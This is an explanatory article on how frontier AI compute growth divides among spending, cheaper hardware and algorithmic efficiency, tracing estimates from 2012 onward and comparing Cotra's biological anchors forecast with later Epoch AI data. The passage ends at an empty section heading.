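# How much of frontier AI progress comes from spending, cheaper hardware and better algorithms

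## The three factors and how they multiply

To train an AI model, a developer runs a large body of text or other data through a neural network, compares the network's output with the right answer, and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters) to bring the next output a little closer. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, so the size of a training run can be measured by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. This number is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Frontier models are the few with the most training compute at release, though the cut-off varies by study, such as the top five or the top ten.

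The training compute of frontier language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Both figures come from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Part of that growth came from bigger budgets, and part came from chips that do more work per dollar. Over the same years, researchers also improved training methods and data, so a given amount of compute now yields a better model. Money, chips and research face different limits, so whether the pace can last depends on how much each has contributed.

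### Why developers want more compute

A language model's training compute, measured in operations, is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. More compute means a larger model, more data, or both. Researchers have fitted equations, called scaling laws, that describe how a model's error falls as compute rises.

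*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated the relation between compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After controlling for release period and developer, it found that ten times the compute was associated with a 0.79 rise in the log-odds of a correct answer, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. On that estimate, a model that got half the questions right would get about 69% right with ten times the compute and 83% with a hundred times. A model that already got 90% right would rise only to 95% with ten times the compute.

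This is a correlation across finished models, not an experiment. Compute alone does not make a good model either. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a very large training run is also a hard engineering problem that requires talented researchers.

### From dollars to effective compute

Two equations carry the whole method. The first is true by definition:

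> training compute (FLOP) = spending (dollars) × price-performance (FLOP per dollar)

Chip makers quote speed in operations per second, which must be converted to operations per dollar. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, in effect multiply the chip's peak speed by its utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves) and by 3,600 seconds, then divide by the price of a chip-hour. Nvidia's H800 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, and a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $22 million. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation between 15% and 35% in the main phase of training and for prices between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour, so the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million.

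The second equation brings in methods and data:

> effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency compares a year's methods with those of a base year. If this year's methods need a quarter of the compute that the base year's methods needed to reach the same performance, algorithmic efficiency is 4, and a run of 10²⁵ operations counts as 4 × 10²⁵ operations of effective compute. OpenAI has compared this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since an operation in 2019 accomplished more than an operation in 2012.

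The idea goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). They imagined a developer who scales up the methods of 2012, with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that", until they match the models of 2018. The compute this would take is the effective compute of the 2018 models. They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold over the period and that each operation achieved 25 times as much, so effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold.

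"Algorithmic" is a loose word here. The usual estimates count any fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, whether it comes from better algorithms or better data, as a 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter explains. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, is an awkward case. It can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but it does not let the developer of the largest model reach a higher level with the same compute. The usual count for the small model also leaves out the compute used to train the large one.

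### Growth factors, logarithms and shares

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one year spending triples, price-performance rises by half and algorithmic efficiency doubles. Effective compute then grows by 3 × 1.5 × 2 = 9 times. The percentages do not add up: increases of 200%, 50% and 100% sum to 350%, while a ninefold rise is an increase of 800%. Logarithms do add up, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts. That gives a way to divide the total:

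> share of a factor = log(growth factor of that factor) ÷ log(growth factor of the product)

| Factor | Growth in a year | Logarithm (base 10) | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3× | 0.477 | 1.58 | 50% |
| Price-performance | 1.5× | 0.176 | 0.58 | 18% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2× | 0.301 | 1.00 | 32% |
| Effective compute | 9× | 0.954 | 3.17 | 100% |

The shares are perhaps easiest to read from the column of doublings. Effective compute doubled a little more than three times in the year, and spending accounts for half of those doublings. The shares don't depend on the base of the logarithm, which cancels in the division, or on the length of the period, as long as the yearly rates hold. Over five years the three factors would grow 243-fold, 7.6-fold and 32-fold, and the shares would still be 50%, 18% and 32%.

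A factor that doesn't change has a growth factor of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so its share is 0%. If a factor shrinks, its share is negative and the other two shares add up to more than 100%. The hardware factor, for example, would shrink in a year when the price per operation rose.

A factor's share also depends on which total is being divided. In the example, spending accounts for half of the growth in effective compute but 73% of the 4.5× growth in training compute, which excludes algorithms. So two studies can report very different shares for the same factor and still agree about the facts. Epoch AI has applied the same rule to training compute alone, dividing its growth among the number of chips, the length of training runs and the speed of each chip.

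### Three meanings of spending

The dollars in the first equation are the compute cost of the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Developers that own their chips are not billed for this, so analysts calculate an amortised cost, which is the share of the hardware's purchase price that belongs to the run. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assume that chips lose value as fast as newer chips improve on them, which leaves a chip with about 72% of its purchase price after a year. For a run of a few months, their formula gives an amortised cost of roughly 32% of the hardware's value for each year of use. A 90-day run on 10,000 new chips, bought at $30,000 apiece for a total of $300 million, would cost about $24 million. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimated $40 million for the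 run, including energy, and $800 million for the hardware.

A company's yearly compute bill is much larger, because it also covers experiments, failed runs, generating training data and serving users. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic alone was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

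Capital expenditure is the money that goes into building and equipping data centres. The same group estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* puts the 2025 total for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at nearly half a trillion dollars. Such totals overlap with AI developers' compute bills but also go far beyond them. OpenAI owned hardly any AI chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of its spending, so its compute bill was rent on hardware that other companies had already counted as capital expenditure. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers.

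The answer depends on which of the three is used. Training costs have been rising about 3.5× a year and the capital expenditure of those five companies about 1.7×. Epoch AI's data on chip prices show that computing per dollar improves about 1.5× a year, but dividing the fivefold annual growth in training compute by the growth in capital expenditure would give nearly 3×.

Longer runs and larger clusters both count as spending, because cost depends on chip-hours. Using the same chips for twice as long adds as much cost as using twice as many chips for the original time. This holds even for a company that owns its hardware, because the chips lose value during the extra time and cannot do other work. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020, so some of the measured growth in spending came from longer runs rather than more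 chips.

A larger training run requires both money for more chips and a training method that can use them all at once, so Hernandez and Brown treated spending and parallelisation as a single item.

### Direct measurements and residuals

According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI (2025)*, growth in compute is relatively straightforward to measure, but the field still lacks a clear accounting of algorithmic progress. When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of its training data, analysts can calculate training compute with the rule 6 × parameters × tokens. Otherwise they estimate it from the number of chips, their speed, the length of the run and a guess at utilisation.

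Price-performance can also be measured directly from price lists and specification sheets. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and performs about 200 times as well. That is about 36 times the performance per dollar. These figures use peak speed, so they miss changes in how much of that speed developers actually use. A developer who raises utilisation from 25% to 35% gets 40% more operations for the same money.

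Spending is harder to measure, because companies seldom disclose what a run cost. Analysts either build the figure up from chip-hours and prices, as Cottier and colleagues did, or treat it as a residual, dividing the growth of training compute by the growth of price-performance. Hernandez and Brown used the residual method in 2020. They assumed that hardware had improved at the pace of the original Moore's law and attributed the rest to money and parallelisation. With this method, any error in the hardware figure also distorts the spending figure. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs (2026)* uses annual growth of 5× for training compute and 1.37× for hardware, which implies 3.65× for spending. With the 1.49× that Epoch AI now gives for chips since 2023, spending growth comes out at 3.4×. Epoch AI's own figure for training costs, 3.5×, lies between the two, but this agreement is only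 limited confirmation, because estimates of training cost usually start from chip-hours and chip prices too.

Algorithmic efficiency has the widest error bars of the three factors. Almost every study measures it as a residual. Researchers compare models released at different times, adjust for the difference in compute, and attribute the remaining improvement to methods and data. Mertens and colleagues, for example, divide what compute does not explain among the release period, the developer and the individual model. The residual also includes errors in estimating undisclosed compute and any gains from preparing a model specifically for the benchmark.

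### Capability and independence

A factor's share of growth in effective compute can't be read as its share of growth in capability. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, measured by a metric such as its error on test data, from its capabilities, the problems it can solve in the world. Performance rises smoothly with compute, while capabilities may appear abruptly. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to compute, but that figure comes from dividing a model's benchmark result among compute, methods common to the whole field, the developer's own techniques and the peculiarities of the model. It isn't comparable to the 68% of a year's growth in effective compute that spending and hardware contribute in the worked example.

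Effective compute is also hard to estimate when a capability is new. Measuring an efficiency gain requires comparing models that reach the same level of performance, and the first model to reach a level has no earlier model to compare it with. Hernandez and Brown give the example of Go, where scaling up an earlier method to the level of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. No measured series includes that gain. They concluded that their method probably understated algorithmic progress.

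Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent of one another. Performance is then g(A × C), where C is training compute, A is that year's algorithmic efficiency and g is a fixed function. Better algorithms therefore save the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. On a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, they shift the whole curve to the left by the same distance.

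A scale-dependent innovation breaks this rule. For example, a new method might halve the compute needed for a run of 10²⁴ operations but cut it to a quarter for a run of 10²⁵. Suppose a developer adopts it at the smaller scale and a year later pays for a run ten times as large, using the same method. Algorithmic efficiency, measured against the old methods, has doubled in that year without any new discovery. This counts as algorithmic progress, but it would not have happened without the extra spending. The 2025 paper on the origin of algorithmic progress reports experiments in which the largest gains grow with scale.

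The factors can also depend on each other through research. New chips do arithmetic faster with less precise numbers, but this helps only if training methods can tolerate the loss of precision, so the gain can be credited to either hardware or algorithms. Researchers also find better algorithms by running experiments, which use much of the compute that doesn't go into final training runs. If budgets stopped growing, the equations would still hold, but algorithmic efficiency might grow more slowly.

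## 2012 to 2020: The first measurements and the first three-part forecast

Researchers first measured the factors one at a time. In 2018 OpenAI estimated how fast training compute had grown, and in 2020 two of its researchers, Hernandez and Brown, estimated how fast algorithmic efficiency had grown. Later in 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, projected spending, hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency separately and combined them in one forecast.

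### The 300,000-fold rise in training compute

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez compared training runs from 2012 to 2017. These ranged from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. The compute used in the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months and grew more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled about every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip does under Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold.

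The post's main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, shows selected results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. Where a publication described the network fully, Amodei and Hernandez counted its operations directly. Otherwise they worked from chip time, usually assuming 33% utilisation. For AlexNet, which was trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, the two methods gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations. They generally aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. An error of that size at one end of the series would change the doubling time by only about a tenth.

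OpenAI attributed part of the rise to better hardware, but most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Between 2012 and 2014 most of the runs used one to eight chips, and between 2014 and 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100. After that, new training methods and faster connections between chips made it possible to use even more. The hardware behind the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computing hardware, so Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could continue for several more years.

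OpenAI later extended the data back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. That would mean better chips alone could account for most of the growth in those five decades, and the faster growth after 2012 came mainly from people using and paying for more chips.

### How long budgets could keep up

Two months after the post, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) worked out how long anyone could afford this pace. Carey estimated that computing for AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. The final run alone would have cost $35 million at Google's public cloud prices, but Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was about a tenth of that.

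Training compute was growing tenfold a year. (Carey used a doubling time of 3.5 months, which was OpenAI's original figure, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* records.) Meanwhile the price of a unit of compute was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest run was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Subtracting the two rates exactly gives 1.05 to 1.3 years, which would bring each of the following limits forward by a few months:

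- A company could spend perhaps $20 billion on one experiment, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would get there in 3.5 to 4.5 years.
- The US government could spend perhaps $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, which is roughly what Carey reckoned the Manhattan Project had cost. That would take five to six years.
- If specialised chips made compute another 1,000 times cheaper, the trend could run for three or four years more, or about ten in all.

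Growth slowed long before anyone reached these limits. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model when it came out in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, according to Epoch AI. That is less than twice the 1.6 × 10²³ in Carey's figures for AlphaGo Zero, released 31 months earlier. On OpenAI's trend, compute would have grown more than 500-fold in those months. A 2021 post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that a model on the trend line would by then have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, also judged that the pace could not last.

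The choice of sample explains part of the break. AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than other models of its time, mostly to simulate games, and it came at the very end of OpenAI's series. But Epoch AI still finds a slowdown around 2018 when it leaves out AlphaGo Zero and a similar program, AlphaGo Master. Growth in the compute of the ten largest models then settles at 4.2× a year. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early runs were small compared with what existing hardware could handle, so developers could scale up quickly to about 10²² operations, after which they needed large dedicated clusters. If this is right, some of the growth before 2018 was a one-time catch-up that more money could not have repeated at the same speed.

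### The compute needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown chose AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, as their fixed level of performance. AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images. Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of later networks, most of them with the recommended settings, and recorded how many passes through the training images each needed to match AlexNet. They then multiplied the passes by the number of images and the operations per image to get the training compute.

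Six networks held the record for efficiency at some point:

| Network | Published | Passes needed | Operations per image (AlexNet = 1) | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 1 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.6 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.74 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.18 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.18 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.5 | 44× |

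The compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold in seven years. It halved about every 16 months, so algorithmic efficiency rose 1.7× a year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period, or 1.4× a year. GoogLeNet saved compute by learning in far fewer passes than AlexNet, though it did more work on each image, while ShuffleNet saved mostly by doing less work per image. The newer VGG-11 needed about 40% more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, although its final accuracy was higher.

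Hernandez and Brown credited the gain to several ideas, including sparser networks, better ways of stabilising training, automated search for good designs and a better choice of network size. They ran few experiments to separate the effects of these ideas, so they relied largely on judgement in assigning credit.

The 44-fold figure depends on details of the procedure. AlexNet was within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30-fold. Smoothing the schedule for shrinking the newer networks' learning steps often changed their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The figure overstates the gain by leaving out the compute that EfficientNet's developers spent searching for its design. It understates the gain by excluding savings from less precise arithmetic and higher utilisation, which appear only in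 measurements of cost. In a competition to train a network to a higher accuracy on ImageNet, entrants cut the cost 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, while the operations needed to reach that accuracy fell only tenfold between 2015 and 2019.

There was little evidence from other tasks, but most of it pointed to faster progress. In 2017, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed 61 times less compute for English-to-French translation than a 2014 method, a gain of almost 4× a year. About a year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero matched it with an eighth of the compute, though a single research group achieved that gain.

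As a first estimate from these figures, spending accounts for about 67% of the growth in effective compute, algorithms for 20% and hardware for 12%. This assumes that hardware improved sevenfold up to 2018, as under Moore's law, which leaves spending and parallelisation to account for the remaining 43,000-fold of the rise in training compute. Algorithmic efficiency rose 25-fold over the same period. Spending's share is still about 65% using Epoch AI's figure of 6.9× a year for growth in frontier models' training compute from 2010 to mid-2020, so the result doesn't depend on AlphaGo Zero's exceptional size.

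The algorithmic share is much less certain because it leaves out the gains behind new capabilities. Hernandez and Brown thought these might add another factor of 100 or more, and a factor of 100 would raise the share to 38%.

### Cotra's three curves

Cotra wanted to estimate when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. She first used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, to estimate how much compute such a model would need with 2020 methods. The lowest anchor, the computation a human brain performs while growing up, gave a median of about 10²⁸ operations, and the highest, the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution, gave about 10⁴¹. She then projected how much effective compute the largest training run would have in each year from 2025 to 2100. Hadshar's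 comparison, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, gives her reasons for each curve at length.

**Spending.** Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Spending would have to double about every six months from 2020, which she thought consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google. For growth after 2025, she worked backwards from an estimate of spending in 2040. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and had market values near $1 trillion, and they could perhaps borrow 10–50% of that value for a sufficiently attractive project. A company might therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a transformative model by 2040. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would take part of the money, leaving about $100 billion for the final training run. Going from $1 billion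 to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two in her text. Hadshar gives the doubling time used in the model itself as 2.5 years.

Cotra capped spending on compute for a single training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, with GDP growing 3% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of US GDP in 2021 at $233 billion. Her precedents were the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which took 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP in their most expensive years, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get*.

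**Price-performance.** This curve started at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2025 and doubled every 2.5 years, up to a maximum of 10²⁴. Progress had slowed to a doubling about every 3.5 years between 2008 and 2018, but Cotra did not want to extend that slow decade over most of a century, because the faster trend before it had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of chip technology. She also expected a one-time gain of about sixfold from chips designed for deep learning, with roughly equal factors from moving data less and from using less precise arithmetic. Optical computing and other new technologies might bring further gains in the long run. She considered her price-performance numbers the least reliable in the report, especially after 2040.

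**Algorithmic efficiency.** Cotra had spent the least time on this curve. Her main evidence was a 16-month halving time for AlexNet and a 13-month halving time for commercial software that solves optimisation problems. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, with the required compute halving every 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She capped the total gain over 2020 at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold. The caps were lowest for the anchors that already implied a small requirement, because these left less room for improvement.

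The year 2040 shows how the curves combine. The example uses Cotra's middle case for a network comparable to the human brain, in which algorithmic efficiency doubles every two years and can rise at most 1,000-fold:

| Curve | 2025 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Price-performance (operations per dollar) | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training compute (operations) | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10³⁰ |
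| Algorithmic efficiency (2020 = 1) | 5.7 | 1,000 |
| Effective compute (operations with 2020 methods) | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10³³ |

Price-performance doubles six times in the 15 years, a 64-fold rise. Algorithmic efficiency would reach 1,024 by 2040, just over its ceiling. The median requirement in this case was 3 × 10³⁴ operations with 2020 methods, so the largest run in 2040 would still be too small by a factor of about 12. Weighing all the anchors, Cotra estimated a 46% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050.

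The forecast also implied that spending, doubling every six months, would provide about 70% of the growth in effective compute up to 2025, much as it had from 2012 to 2018. Between 2025 and 2040, spending would provide only a third of the growth, while price-performance would provide 30% and algorithms 37%.

### The forecast against the outcome

| Growth in a year | Forecast, 2020–2025 | Forecast after 2025 | Observed since 2020 |
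|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 4× | 1.4× | 3.5× |
| Price-performance | 1.3× | 1.3× | 1.4–1.5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2–1.4× | 1.2–1.4× | about 3× |

Cotra's spending curve was slightly too steep at first. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a training run costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021, but Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost about $40 million. If spending grew 3.5× a year from there, the largest run would pass $1 billion in late 2025, close to the date she forecast. By 2022, after technology shares fell, she had become less confident that the billion-dollar run would happen on schedule.

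Other forecasters did much worse. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, a group of forecasters with strong track records gave a median forecast of $35 million for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024, with the cost doubling only every 8.4 years after that. One team cited Carey's argument that the trend could not last. But Carey's limits applied to spending that grew tenfold a year from $10 million, and they left plenty of room for slower growth.

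It is too early to judge Cotra's forecast that spending would grow more slowly after 2025. Such a slowdown would be a sharp change, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading machines had been doubling every year.

The forecast growth rate for price-performance was a little low. The level is harder to check. In 2022 Cotra raised her figure for 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, because she had started from an outdated chip, used rental prices two to three times higher than large companies pay, and assumed that developers use only a third of a chip's peak speed. Hadshar reports an Epoch AI estimate from 2023 that was even higher. But the rented H800 in the earlier cost example does about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, very close to the original forecast. The level can vary several-fold depending on whether a company rents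 or owns its chips and how well it uses them, even when the trend is the same.

Together, Cotra's first two curves imply that training compute would grow 5.3× a year from 2020 to 2025. The observed rate was about 5×.

The forecast's largest error was in algorithmic efficiency. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares a forecast of about 1.3× a year with an observed 3×, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three later estimates for language models of roughly 3× to 4×. Over five years, 3× a year compounds to 243-fold, while Cotra's range gives between 2.7-fold and 5.7-fold. Her downward adjustment caused only part of the gap, because the unadjusted AlexNet rate would have given just 13-fold. Astral Codex Ten argues that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the easy improvements, whereas efficiency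 rises faster on tasks at the frontier. Hernandez and Brown's paper also reported a translation result of almost 4× a year, which would have been a much better guide, though it came from comparing two systems.

Cotra's reason for choosing a slower rate is still untested, because the later estimates also come from existing tasks and not from a transformative model. But the rate she chose had a large effect on her dates. Astral Codex Ten reports that when John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030.

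## 2021 to 2023: Price data, and one model for all three factors

Cotra chose several of her growth rates by judgement because there was little data on chip prices, training costs and algorithms. Over the next three years, researchers, many of them at Epoch AI, collected much of the missing data. It confirmed her figure for hardware and suggested her figure for algorithms was too low, but did not settle how fast spending at the frontier was growing.

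### The price of computing on 470 chips

Most developers train their models on graphics processing units (GPUs). Before 2022, estimates of how long GPUs took to deliver ten times as much computing per dollar ranged from 5 to almost 15 years. For Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu merged two older datasets into one covering 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. They divided each chip's peak speed by its price and fitted an exponential trend to the results.

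| Chips | Number | Doubling time in years (95% interval) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | 470 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 1.33× |
| GPUs used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 1.40× |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 1.26× |
| All GPUs with 16-bit data | 91 | 2.30 (1.69–3.62) | 1.35× |

The first row almost exactly matches the 2.5 years Cotra had assumed. The GPUs used in machine learning seem to have improved faster, but with only 26 chips the difference is not statistically significant. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also suspected that part of the difference came from buyers choosing better-value chips over time, since the older chips in this group were middling value for their time and the newer ones were among the best on the market. They therefore recommended about 2.5 years as the underlying rate.

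That is the right choice for forecasting hardware, but perhaps not for explaining past growth in training compute. A developer who moves from mediocre chips to good ones gets more operations per dollar, but nobody can repeat that gain once everyone is buying the best chips.

The number format can matter more than the sample. Every row of the table except the last counts operations on 32-bit numbers, but neural networks can train with less precise ones. Lohn and Musser calculated that in 32-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, offered only 5% more operations per dollar of cloud rental than the V100 of 2017. But with reduced precision, Nvidia's newest chips trained models two to three times faster than those of 2017. A 2023 follow-up, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, added data on 47 chips used in notable experiments. According to Pilz and colleagues, it put the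 doubling time for machine-learning chips at about two years and found a further gain of up to tenfold from specialisation, such as hardware support for less precise numbers.

People also cite much faster rates. According to "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, GPU speed increases 25-fold every five years, or 1.9× a year, but this doesn't account for price. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) objects that such calculations compare 16-bit arithmetic on old chips with 4-bit arithmetic on new ones, which gives nearly double the rate of progress the paper finds. It also calls further gains of this kind implausible.

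### What 124 training runs cost

Ben Cottier's 2023 report for Epoch AI used the GPU trend to convert training compute into dollars, assuming 35% utilisation and a hardware lifetime of two years for every system. If these values are off by the same factor for every system, the error changes the cost estimates but not their growth rate. The estimates leave out electricity, which for GPT-3 would have added about $167,000 to a hardware cost of $0.7 million to $1.1 million.

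Across 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022, the cost of the final training run grew 3.1× a year, with a 90% interval of 2.3× to 3.6×. Across the 25 large-scale systems, all published since late 2015, it grew 1.6× a year, with an interval of 1.3× to 2.5×. Cottier divided compute by the same hardware trend in both cases, so spending accounts for a smaller share of the growth in training compute among the large systems (62%) than in the full sample (about 81%).

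The full sample consists mostly of ordinary research projects, whose budgets had a lot of room to grow. Its trend line rises from two cents in 2009 to $80,000 in 2022. The large-scale sample contains only systems that used far more compute than was normal when they appeared. Its trend line rises less steeply because it begins with expensive outliers, including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Cottier put AlphaGo Zero's final run at $1.5 million, and no system cost more until about four years later, when Nvidia and Microsoft's language model Megatron-Turing NLG cost $2.1 million.

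Cottier saw this problem and pointed out that the large systems could not stay on the slower path for long, because ordinary systems would overtake them. He still concluded that spending at the frontier had slowed. Forecasts depend heavily on which growth rate is used. If costs grow from the estimated $3.3 million spent on Minerva, a Google language model, in 2022, the most expensive training run would reach 1% of US GDP in 2032 at the faster rate and in 2047 at the slower one. Cottier's best guess was 2040.

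Later estimates did not support the slower rate. GPT-4 came out less than a year after Minerva and cost about $40 million, according to the later estimate by Cottier and colleagues, though this figure and Minerva's come from different methods. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) estimates growth for the largest models at a rate equivalent to 2.8× a year, much closer to the rate for the full sample.

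As a check, Cottier also priced the Nvidia GPUs behind 48 of the systems. With these prices, costs grew 2.8× a year, a little below the main estimate, but were about twice as high on average. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs gave roughly 2.5 times less computing per dollar than the general trend. Cottier thought that Nvidia charged a premium for them, and that buyers were also paying for fast connections between chips, which aren't counted in operations per dollar.

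### Nine months, or anything from 4 to 25

Hernandez and Brown had measured algorithmic efficiency by how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that choosing an easier or harder accuracy target could have changed their measured pace of progress by a factor of about ten. Better algorithms seem to save little compute when the target is easy, because an old network can reach it with some extra compute. An old network may never reach a hard target with any amount of compute, in which case nearly all the progress is attributed to better algorithms.

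To avoid choosing a target, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one equation to the published results of 124 image-recognition models on ImageNet:

> accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)
>
> C = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(training compute)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. D has the same form as C, with the number of training images in place of compute. Because the equation multiplies the two parts, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. One year of progress raises C by 0.159, the same as multiplying compute by 2.8. On these point estimates, the compute needed for a given accuracy halves about every eight months. The paper's headline figure is nine months, which means algorithmic efficiency rises 2.5× a year.

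The 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, or 8× to 1.4× a year. Algorithms improved no faster than chips at the slow end of that range, and faster than every estimate of spending growth at the fast end. The sample is small for an equation with this many unknowns, and Erdil and Besiroglu had to add prior assumptions to keep the estimates for data realistic. They found no clear sign that newer methods needed fewer images, so the progress they measured came almost entirely from better use of compute.

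Their result changes the earlier estimate that algorithms accounted for 20% of the growth in effective compute from 2012 to 2018. If the compute needed halves every nine months, efficiency rises 256-fold over six years instead of 25-fold. With the same 300,000-fold rise in training compute, the algorithmic share is then about 31%. The ends of the interval give 14% and 50%, so the image recognition data alone can't show whether algorithms were a minor contributor or as important as spending and hardware together.

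Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to the gain in accuracy, rather than in effective compute, between pairs of models. If one changes the year (which stands for algorithms), the compute and the data one at a time, the credit each receives depends on the order, so they averaged over all six orders, a method known as Shapley values. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a 2015 network, algorithms account for 65% of the gain and compute for 35%. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much larger network from 2022, the shares are 42% for algorithms, 44% for compute and 15% for data.

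### When one model would cost as much as the US economy produces

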